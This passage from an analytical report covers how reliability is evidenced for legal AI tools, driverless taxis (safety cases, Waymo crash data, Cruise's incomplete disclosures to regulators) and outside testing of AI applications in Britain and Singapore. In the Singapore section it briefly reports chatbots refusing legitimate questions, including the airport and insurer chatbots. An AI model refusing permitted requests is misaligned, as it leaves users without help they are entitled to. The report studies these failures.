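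The materials rely on training, checklists and human review instead of measurements. Williams cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi in which a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring verification of AI output. Checking each citation will expose an invented case, but even a diligent reviewer would have to repeat the research to discover that the AI had overlooked the most important precedent.

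Williams cites a study in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, but the study covered only a few products, which have since changed. In a 2026 test of citation-checking software, the most sensitive system caught 83% of errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. A lawyer cannot use either result to work out how often a current tool will fail at a particular task.

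Courts have good evidence about software that sorts documents by their relevance to a lawsuit. Lawyers can label a sample of the documents and calculate the software's recall and precision, and courts have accepted this method for more than a decade. Some error rates can also be measured for AI-written documents. An evaluator could have a tool draft 500 briefs on different cases and count how many contain an invented citation. Williams overstates the difficulty in arguing that such statistics do not apply to these documents because each one is unique, and Williams's own proposals include failure rates for each task. Missing precedents and misread cases are harder to count, because evaluators must pay experts to find them.

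Without such tests, judges have had to devise their own. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York case from 2024, an expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a financial estimate. The judge entered the same question into Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different figures. This showed that Copilot's answers varied, but three attempts were not enough to show how often they were wrong. The judge ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

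## Automated vehicles: safety cases and evidence from the road

A company that wants to run driverless taxis has to argue that they are reliable before anyone has been hurt. Engineers call this kind of assurance case a safety case. Often nobody has the job of challenging it, whereas a driver in court can call an expert to dispute a speed estimate. British operators of railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms were writing safety cases long before AI developers adopted the idea.

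### The parts of a safety case

ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes the main components of a safety case. The top-level component is a goal, such as safe operation in a particular place. Claims state the properties the system needs to meet that goal, and each may rest on narrower sub-claims. Evidence consists of test results, logs and other records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claims, and assumptions are statements accepted without further proof.

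The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to neglect. A folder of 500 test reports is not a safety case, because a reader can't tell from it why those tests were the right ones or what they show together. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) describes a process in which a project team chooses its goals, acts to build the necessary properties into the system, and then compiles evidence of those actions. A team that follows these steps will collect plenty of evidence that supports its own case.

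A good safety case therefore needs a search for defeaters, which are evidence or reasoning that would overturn a claim. A crash on a test track can show that a claim is false. A faulty sensor log can make evidence worthless. Evidence can also be sound but fail to support the claim, as with the daytime tests of the speed-estimating program.

### A small case for a driverless taxi

Suppose a company wants to run 100 driverless taxis in one city. Its top claim might be that release 7 of its software, in one model of car, can carry passengers on the city's surface streets at up to 45 miles per hour, in any weather except snow and thick fog, without unreasonable risk. The company considers the risk reasonable if serious-injury crashes are no more than half as frequent as for human drivers on the same streets, and no known hazard remains that a practical change would remove.

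| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car avoids people and vehicles that enter its path | Simulation, track tests, supervised driving | Simulated pedestrians move unlike real ones |
| The car detects conditions outside its limits and stops safely | Trials in thickening fog | Fog forms faster than in any trial |
| The car stays under control if a part fails | Deliberate faults in brakes, sensors and computers | The backup computer shares a power supply with the main one |
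| The car does no further harm after a collision | Staged collisions with dummies | A person lies where no sensor can see |
| Remote staff can help when the car is unsure | Response times from supervised driving | Hundreds of requests arrive together |

The argument is that analysts went through every stage of a journey, listed what could go wrong, and found that these five sub-claims cover everything on the list. It assumes that the maps are current and that other road users behave much as they did during testing. The list is the weakest point, because no test result can show that the analysts thought of everything.

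To test the first sub-claim, the company simulates 3,000 pedestrians stepping into the road, and the car hits none of them. By the 3/n rule, the collision rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but only for simulated pedestrians. To check the simulator, engineers restage 60 cases on a track with a moving dummy. On wet tarmac, the real car starts to brake 0.2 seconds later than the simulated one. At 30 miles per hour, it travels an extra 2.7 metres in that time, enough to hit some of the pedestrians it missed in simulation. The company can correct the simulator and repeat all 3,000 runs, or restrict the claim to dry roads.

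The last defeater in the table resembles a real event. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sent a burst of confirmation requests to remote staff, and delays in answering left some cars stopped at junctions. Response times from ordinary days would not have revealed the problem, because requests then arrive separately.

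### What UL 4600 asks for

Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, first published UL 4600 in April 2020. It is a voluntary standard for evaluating products that operate without human supervision, and it requires the developer to write a safety case with explicit claims, arguments and evidence. It does not prescribe a type of sensor, a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

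Much of the standard lists topics that the case must address, including the operating conditions, machine learning, maintenance, road users outside the vehicle, and the company's safety culture. Some items are mandatory, while for others the developer may explain why they don't apply. The lists also include examples and common pitfalls, so developers are less likely to overlook a hazard.

An independent assessor must review the safety case. The developer must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the case is wrong. If the taxi company claims that remote staff answer 99% of requests within ten seconds, it must measure response times in service and treat a drop to 95% as a fault in the case, even if no accident follows. Pan and colleagues propose a similar "reliability case" for AI systems in general, with stated triggers for renewing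 the evidence.

Like the European quality management standard, UL 4600 leaves a gap by letting the developer choose what counts as acceptable risk. Someone else, presumably a regulator, has to judge that choice.

### Why driving alone proves safety slowly

It would be simpler to let the cars drive and count the deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how long that would take. In 2013 there were 32,719 deaths on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With each mile as a trial, the 3/n rule gives the distance that driverless cars must cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no worse:

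n ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. A single death during that time would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Even then, the company would have shown only that its cars are no more deadly than the average driver. To show that they are better, it needs enough deaths to compare two rates. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

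n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the true rate for the driverless cars. The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of declaring the cars better when they aren't, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars are 20% safer than people, the answer is about 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same fleet. The gap between the rates is squared, so small improvements are very expensive to demonstrate. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

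Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough for the first kind of test. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would also need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies.

In 2015 Google had 55 test cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now covers about 50 million driverless miles in three months. It drove most of those miles while carrying the public. The road record can therefore confirm or refute the decision to remove the driver, but it couldn't have supported that decision at the time, so a company has to make the safety case before it removes the driver.

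### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The reductions below come from its safety data page, which compares the cars with human drivers over the same distance and counts crashes regardless of fault. The crash counts are calculated from the page's published rates and differences.

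| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo plots its own confidence intervals in charts. The intervals in the table come from the counts alone and treat the human rate as exactly known, so they slightly understate the uncertainty. They account only for chance variation, not for error in the human benchmark, which could shift every figure.

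The benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows have no such correction, which probably favours the human drivers.

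Crash rates are easy to compare wrongly because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company's fleet usually contributes one vehicle to each crash, so comparing its crashes with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look far worse than it was. Waymo counts vehicles on both sides of the comparison. News reports can introduce further errors. Dow (2026), in *Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries in 271 million autonomous miles*, reported 841 fewer crashes with injuries as 841 fewer injuries.

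Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, at 48% (88 instead of 169), and these made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. They matter for a safety case because a car that brakes unexpectedly could cause more of them, whoever is legally at fault.

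Waymo's reported reduction in serious-injury crashes has grown with each recent update. It was 92% over about 170 million miles to December 2025, and 94% over more than 220 million miles in the analysis published in June (Waymo, 2026). These percentages are consistent with the same three crashes over a growing distance. The count may still rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" until the report arrives. One more serious crash would lower the latest figure to 93%, which would hardly affect the conclusion. Waymo (2025) also describes the data page as a "living dataset" whose methods can change between releases.

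### Outside checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found in its own comparison that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The institute counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This rule takes judgement to apply, and other researchers might have drawn the line elsewhere. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). With 64 crashes, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction.

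The result for San Francisco was much weaker, at 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo's own page shows 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both figures can be right because they cover different years and different kinds of crash. But Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, and a higher benchmark makes any fleet look better. Waymo's figure for San Francisco therefore depends heavily on how well the benchmark adjusts for dense streets. In Austin, the institute found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

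Insurance claims are another check, and they depend less on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%, which makes it less likely that Waymo's advantage comes only from newer vehicles. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the research with Waymo, so the study is less independent than the institute's.

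One criticism of Waymo's injury comparison is that its cars often drive empty, while a human-driven car always contains at least one person who can be hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries. This is a good defense of the size of the overall effect, but empty seats may still explain some of the reduction in injuries.

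The operating conditions also limit the claim, and the record would not support one about rural roads in winter. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of its cities gets much snow, and it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. The traffic data cannot be adjusted for time of day.

Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo, because federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS notes that only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. This method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes more or less often than human drivers do. A federal requirement to report driverless miles would fix this at little cost, and it is hard to see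 a good reason against it.

### What is still too rare to measure

Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistical comparison. At the national rate in RAND's calculation, 271 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none over that distance about 20% of the time, so even a record that good would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer. The formula for a record with no deaths does not apply either, since people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. A comparison that ignores fault has to include this crash, even though the Waymo was not to blame.

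Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars would prevent familiar kinds of fatal crash, but it can't reveal new kinds that only a machine would cause, because every crash in the study was originally between human drivers.

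Individual cities and software versions raise the same difficulty. Waymo's Atlanta record shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet with their crash rate would have none about one time in seven. Waymo also pools data from all its software releases. Suppose a new release drives 50 million miles in its first three months. If it were as bad as human drivers, it would have about ten serious crashes, and Waymo would soon notice. If it were twice as bad as earlier releases, the expected number would rise from about half a crash to one. No one could detect that from serious crashes alone, so the case for each release has to rely on simulation, track tests and more frequent minor events.

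### The careful and competent driver in British and UN law

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, but Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter comparison. The government must publish a statement of safety principles intended to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads in Great Britain become safer overall. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally, and officials must take the principles into account when deciding whether it passes.

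A careful driver is a harder benchmark than an average one, but how much harder depends on the outcome measured. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of the fatal crashes that Kalra and Paddock considered. If a careful driver would avoid all of those and none of the others, the benchmark would fall to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show that it meets the benchmark would rise from 275 million to about 466 million miles. These figures are rough because nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers cover. For serious injuries, Waymo is well below the harder benchmark. Even if careful drivers had half as many such crashes as average ones, they would have had 29 over the distance Waymo drove, while Waymo had three.

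The test is hard to apply because nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. A regulator can estimate their crash rate by removing the worst drivers from the data, or it can model such a driver and compare the model's reactions with the automated system's in set situations. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, takes the second approach, but only for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Its guidance includes a model of how a skilled driver responds when another car cuts in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, so a car at 60 kilometres per hour travels about 19 metres before it slows. The automated system should avoid any collision that the model driver would have avoided.

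Such a model gives testers a clear pass mark, which most rules for AI in other fields do not. But it covers only situations that somebody has written down, so a car could brake perfectly for every vehicle that cuts in and still drive into wet concrete.

Neither regime is complete. The British government announced in June 2025 that it would fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of taxi-like services from spring 2026. The Department for Transport gathered evidence on the statement of safety principles in the summer of 2025. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft regulation covering automated driving in general. It was scheduled for a vote that June and, if adopted, would take effect in early 2027. Under the draft, authorities would audit the manufacturer's safety management, examine its safety case, test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and receive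 reports from vehicles in service.

American federal law has no equivalent approval for driverless cars. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with vehicle standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards. California requires permits, which its regulators can suspend. Both federal and state regulators depend on what the companies tell them.

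### What Cruise told its regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

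Cruise had video of the whole sequence by the next morning. In meetings with city, state and federal officials, its staff played or tried to play the full recording. According to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, internet problems probably interrupted the video in some of those meetings, and the staff had decided to rely on it rather than explain what happened. They did not tell the officials that the car had moved off again and dragged the woman. The clip that Cruise showed journalists ended before the dragging began, and Cruise's first written report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging.

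California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen footage only up to the first stop and learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise disputed this. On 24 October the department suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it judged that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, and its chief executive resigned in November.

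The later fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. California's Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid another $500,000. Losing the permits cost Cruise much more than the fines. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

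The dragging was a defeater for the basic safety claim that the car does no further harm after a collision. Cruise had evidence of it in its own records within hours, but a regulator who heard only about the first impact would have concluded that a human driver had caused the accident and that the robotaxi had braked as well as it could. Showing officials a video without an explanation was a poor way to communicate that evidence, even if they had all seen the whole recording. Requiring companies to report in writing everything the vehicle did until its final stop, with the full data attached, would protect regulators better. The British Act goes part of the way by making it a crime for a company to give false safety information or to withhold information it must provide.

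### Two objections to safety cases

Like Cruise's staff, anyone who writes a safety case has a reason to present their evidence favourably. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends that they look for ways it could be dangerous.

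The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had been completed only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they did not look carefully for hazards.

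Supporters of safety cases reply that this was a bad case, and that a good one includes an organised search for defeaters and an independent assessment. That is fair, but the Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, which the Nimrod review criticised severely. Companies normally choose and pay their own assessors, who know that a harsh report may lose them future work. An assessor chosen by the regulator and paid from a levy on the industry would have less to lose. Requiring companies to list the defeaters they found and what they changed as a result would also help, because a company that had searched thoroughly would be very unlikely to have found none.

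The other complaint is that a safety case rarely includes an estimate of how confident anyone should be in its conclusion. Suppose the taxi company is 95% confident in each of its five sub-claims. If doubts about them are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If one hidden mistake would undermine all five, the chance could be as high as 95%. In the worst case, where no two sub-claims can be false at once, it is 75%. These figures don't allow for a hazard missing from the list, and for most sub-claims the 95% would be somebody's opinion.

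Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen in 2017 and found that each could produce implausible results, such as high confidence despite a serious gap in the evidence. A single number for the whole case would therefore be more likely to mislead a regulator than to help one. It is better to give numbers where tests support them, as with the 3,000 simulated pedestrians, and to state the remaining doubts in words next to the claims they affect.

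Regulators can check a robotaxi company's confidence against what happened on the road, because common failures soon show up in the number of crashes per mile. If the company predicts, before carrying passengers, at most five serious crashes in its first 50 million miles and then has twelve, its safety case was wrong somewhere, even if the assessor thought well of it. Few other AI systems have this advantage, and frontier models, whose developers now write safety arguments too, do not.

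## Outside testing of AI applications in the United Kingdom and Singapore

Most organisations that use AI have no equivalent of a crash record that would show whether their confidence is justified. A hospital that builds an application on a language model may take months to notice the application's errors, or may never notice. It can hire an outside firm to test the application, and the British and Singaporean governments both want a market for such services. Britain has concentrated on guidance and professional standards, while Singapore began by pairing companies with testers to see what they would learn.

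### What each technique can show

The UK government's introductory toolkit describes six assurance techniques with worked examples. It mentions performance testing but does not give it its own entry.

Risk assessments and impact assessments come before any measurement. In the toolkit's examples, an online education platform holds workshops to collect staff concerns about personalised videos, and a waste company completes a questionnaire on how AI sorting could affect fairness and the environment. These assessments help a tester decide which failures to look for, but they don't produce a failure rate, and they miss any hazard that nobody thought of.

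A bias audit may show that a tool's errors mostly affect one group, but a tool can pass the audit without being reliable. A hiring tool that picked applicants at random would treat every group alike and still be useless. A compliance audit gives less direct evidence of reliability than a bias audit does, because it covers the firm's conduct and not the tool's results.

Conformity assessment compares a product or process with written requirements. Where a firm uses an outside assessor, government policy is that the assessor should be accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that checks assessors. The resulting certificate is evidence of a low failure rate only if the requirements include a low failure rate.

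Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. The toolkit's example is a bank that hires consultants to verify a model for assessing mortgage applications. They might prove that raising an applicant's income and changing nothing else never lowers the score. Such a proof would cover every possible applicant, which no amount of testing could, but it would not show that people with high scores repay their loans. A proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a good answer from a chatbot. The UK government therefore goes too far when it writes that verification ensures that any potential errors are found before use.

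Performance testing is the only one of the seven that directly estimates how often a system fails in use. *Evaluating the Performance & Robustness of an AI System for Chest X-ray* describes a test by Resaro, a commercial firm, on real images close to those in routine use. Resaro compared the AI with working radiologists and checked how common image faults affected its performance. The firm did not rely on the vendor's accuracy figures because accuracy can change significantly with the mix of patients.

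techUK's *Ethics in Action* (2024), a paper from the British technology industry's membership body, links these techniques to the five principles in the government's white paper. The principles define the outcomes that AI systems should achieve, and techniques and standards are the means of demonstrating them. For "safety, security and robustness", techUK recommends formal verification, deliberate attempts to break the system, and checks for changes in the data. It also points to standards such as ISO/IEC 24029-2, on the robustness of neural networks.

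techUK's example for that principle comes from defence. The IT company Kainos ran workshops for the Defence AI Centre based on the Ministry of Defence's five principles, which include reliability. Teams discussed what would happen if somebody used a system outside its intended setting, and their answers typically shaped the later tests. This is a sensible use of risk assessment, but techUK gives no test results, so the example doesn't show whether any system passed.

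### Singapore's pilot

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 17 organisations with generative AI applications worked with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Britain and the United States. Sixteen applications were live, though seven of them were only in beta or available to a limited group of users. Five served the public, and the others staff.

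Testers had to examine the whole application, not just its language model. Each deployer decided which risks mattered. Some began with a long list of known AI risks and rated each one, while others asked what could hurt their users. The owner of a Malaysian customer service chatbot worried about offending religious sensitivities, and Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused legitimate questions. Inaccurate or incomplete answers were the most common concern.

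Testers had to take care when turning a concern into a measurement. For example, a standard "faithfulness" score can measure whether the source supports everything in a summary, or only whether the summary avoids contradicting the source. An invented detail about something the source doesn't mention would fail only the first test.

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or making suitable test data. Ready-made benchmarks worked for general risks such as toxic language, but they contained no questions about a company's own documents. Testers therefore used old records, had language models write questions, or invented users with different needs. Resaro introduced missing values and numerical errors into 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant.

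Most testers ran a few hundred cases, which by the rule of three is too few to show that a failure rate is much below 1%. A tester would need about 92,000 prompts to have 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. A guest article in the foundation's report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, gives the number as about 10,000, but the chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 prompts is only 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

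### Checking the automated graders

People cannot read thousands of answers, so testers used a language model as a judge in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the foundation's text and table give different counts). A judge's mistakes can outnumber the real failures it finds. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong. A judge that catches 18 of those and wrongly fails 49 (5%) of the 980 good answers will report 67 failures, more than three times the true number.

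The usual safeguard was to have human experts mark some of the same answers and compare their marks with the judge's. This works less well when failures are rare. A random sample of 100 answers from that chatbot would contain about two wrong ones, far too few to estimate how often the judge misses wrong answers. The experts should also mark a batch with many known errors.

Verify AI, which tested an insurer's chatbot, combined human marking with statistical checks. It preferred the judges that gave the most consistent verdicts, though a consistent judge can still be wrong. The accounting firm PwC also warned that a judge could be biased if it uses the same family of models as the application, although PwC had not seen this in its own tests.

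The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot's published findings are mostly about testing, and readers cannot tell from the main report how reliable the 17 applications were. Outside testing is evidently feasible, since many of the exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

### A hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory report on any tissue removed. The application uses a version of Anthropic's Claude to extract eight key facts, such as the number of polyps, and to recommend follow-up under American guidelines, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025). The hospital hoped eventually to use it without a person checking every summary.

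The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a general-purpose metric. Such a metric may give every fact equal weight, although a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary worthless. The testing firm SoftServe replaced the single score with separate checks on about 100 anonymised past reports, for which medical experts had supplied the correct answers:

- whether the eight facts matched the experts' facts
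- whether the recommendation matched the experts' recommendation
- whether the facts agreed with each other, so that a report of no adenomas (a kind of polyp) did not also give a size for the largest one
- whether the recommendation followed from the extracted facts under the guidelines, which SoftServe had written out as computer code

Simple scripts could do all of this without a language model as judge. SoftServe also planned to look for contradictions in the experts' answers but did not do so during the pilot. The whole exercise took the two organisations about 30 hours.

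The accuracy figures are confidential, but the case study reports that the software sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. For example, if the guidelines call for an early check after either many polyps or one large one, the software can miscount the polyps of a patient who has a large one and still recommend the right follow-up. The same miscount could lead to a wrong recommendation for a patient without a large polyp, so testing only the recommendations would overstate how well the software reads reports.

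The case study also reports that extracting facts one at a time was significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once. This result is hard to interpret because the case study describes the facts extracted one at a time as the reference answers.

Even if the software made no errors on 100 reports, its failure rate could still be nearly 3%. If it got each of the eight facts right 98% of the time, independently, only 85% of summaries would be free of error. The case study acknowledges that 100 reports cannot capture the variety of real ones and recommends calculating how many the hospital needs, with 1,000 as an illustration. A test of 1,000 reports with no errors would lower the maximum plausible failure rate to 0.3%. The case study also suggests attaching a confidence score to each fact and sending doubtful cases to a doctor, which would help only if the software tends to be less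 confident when it is wrong.

### The sandbox, the starter kits and accreditation

A continuing programme replaced the pilot on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. That total may include the pilot's 17, since the newest group had 13. Those 13 included a legal research tool, a chatbot that gives children emotional support, and Changi General Hospital's second application, which answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses.

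IMDA turned the lessons into a voluntary starter kit. The 2025 consultation draft covered four risks: invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to attack. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* says that developers still lack benchmarks for particular settings, and IMDA plans to expand it in stages.

On 14 October 2026, Singapore added a kit for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. Only three of the pilot's applications had used a model to direct a workflow of several steps. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. Testers therefore have to examine an agent's steps as well as its final answer. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber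 resilience taskforce* describes a four-step method that starts with identifying risks and designing tests.

Singapore is also trying to make test results comparable between countries. In April 2026 it proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and adversarial testing of generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

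AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the same October announcement included a scheme to accredit testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation had first announced the scheme in May, and it presented the first accredited firms on the day of the official launch.

### Britain's roadmap

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 524 companies in the AI assurance market added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and that the figure could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fall. Third-party firms make up a fairly small part of this market, and the roadmap describes the quality of what they sell as "currently unclear".

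The roadmap lists three remedies open to the government: supporting qualifications for individual testers, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting whole firms. It favours the first for now. Certifying a process can be slow and expensive, and might wrongly imply that best practice is settled. Accreditation depends on technical standards that are still few and narrow. The roadmap also describes a regulated profession as premature, so it calls for a consortium to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and suggests certifying auditors first.

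The consortium must also identify what information testers need. Depending on the service, this could range from a few documents to the model's inner workings. Clients worry about revealing commercial secrets, and some do not keep the relevant records in a form they could share. The roadmap suggests secure environments in which a tester can examine a system without taking anything away. The government's AI Security Institute has piloted this arrangement with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

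A year later, most of this was unfinished. techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 28 September, describes the code, the skills framework and the information map as under way. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs the consortium. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* assigns the measurement work to the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute, and the laboratory now leads a new Centre for AI Measurement. Under the roadmap, an £11 million innovation fund was to take applications from spring 2026, but the agenda for the September meeting still included what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

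### Can a paid tester be independent?

An outside tester did not build the application and may have seen dozens like it, but the client pays the tester, decides what to test and controls what the tester can see. Three of Singapore's case studies show how much these arrangements vary.

| Application | Test material | What the tester could see | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital report summaries | About 100 past reports | The extracted facts and the experts' answers | About 30 hours |
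| Bank email drafts | 20 invented customers at first, then more | The system's instructions, and drafts that the bank generated | About 620 hours |
| Insurer's road safety chatbot | About 160,000 queries | Final answers only | About 46 hours |

The bank was Standard Chartered, whose application drafts emails to wealthy clients. Its staff ran the application and passed the drafts to PwC, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025). Nothing suggests that the bank left any drafts out, but a tester who doesn't run the application has to trust that it received them all. Because the results are confidential, a customer of the bank could learn very little from the published account, which also disclaims all liability, including for negligence.

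Verify AI could send the insurer's chatbot as many questions as it liked, but the insurer kept the model and its safeguards secret. The AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) records that the chatbot often invented answers and that many apparent errors were refusals to answer. The testers could measure these failures, but they could not see which passages the chatbot had retrieved, so finding the causes was slow and difficult and they could say little about how to fix them.

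Defenders of the market reply that a client who pays for a test usually wants the truth, since a fault found by a tester costs less than one found by a customer. Deployers also understand their own risks, and an outsider who set the scope alone might have spent the hospital's 30 hours on offensive language. These arguments are good when only the client relies on the result, but much weaker when the client wants a favourable report to show to buyers, because a narrow scope and a lenient tester then help the client.

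Accreditation is the main response to the lack of qualifications. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* is free and lasts 12 months. Assessors check a firm's track record, finances and capacity, and judge its technical skill against guidance such as the starter kit. At a conference in May, before the scheme opened, a representative of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation would let testers prove that "there is independence". However, the listed criteria do not include independence from the client. The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that an AI system is safe, and that a test does not cover later changes to the system.

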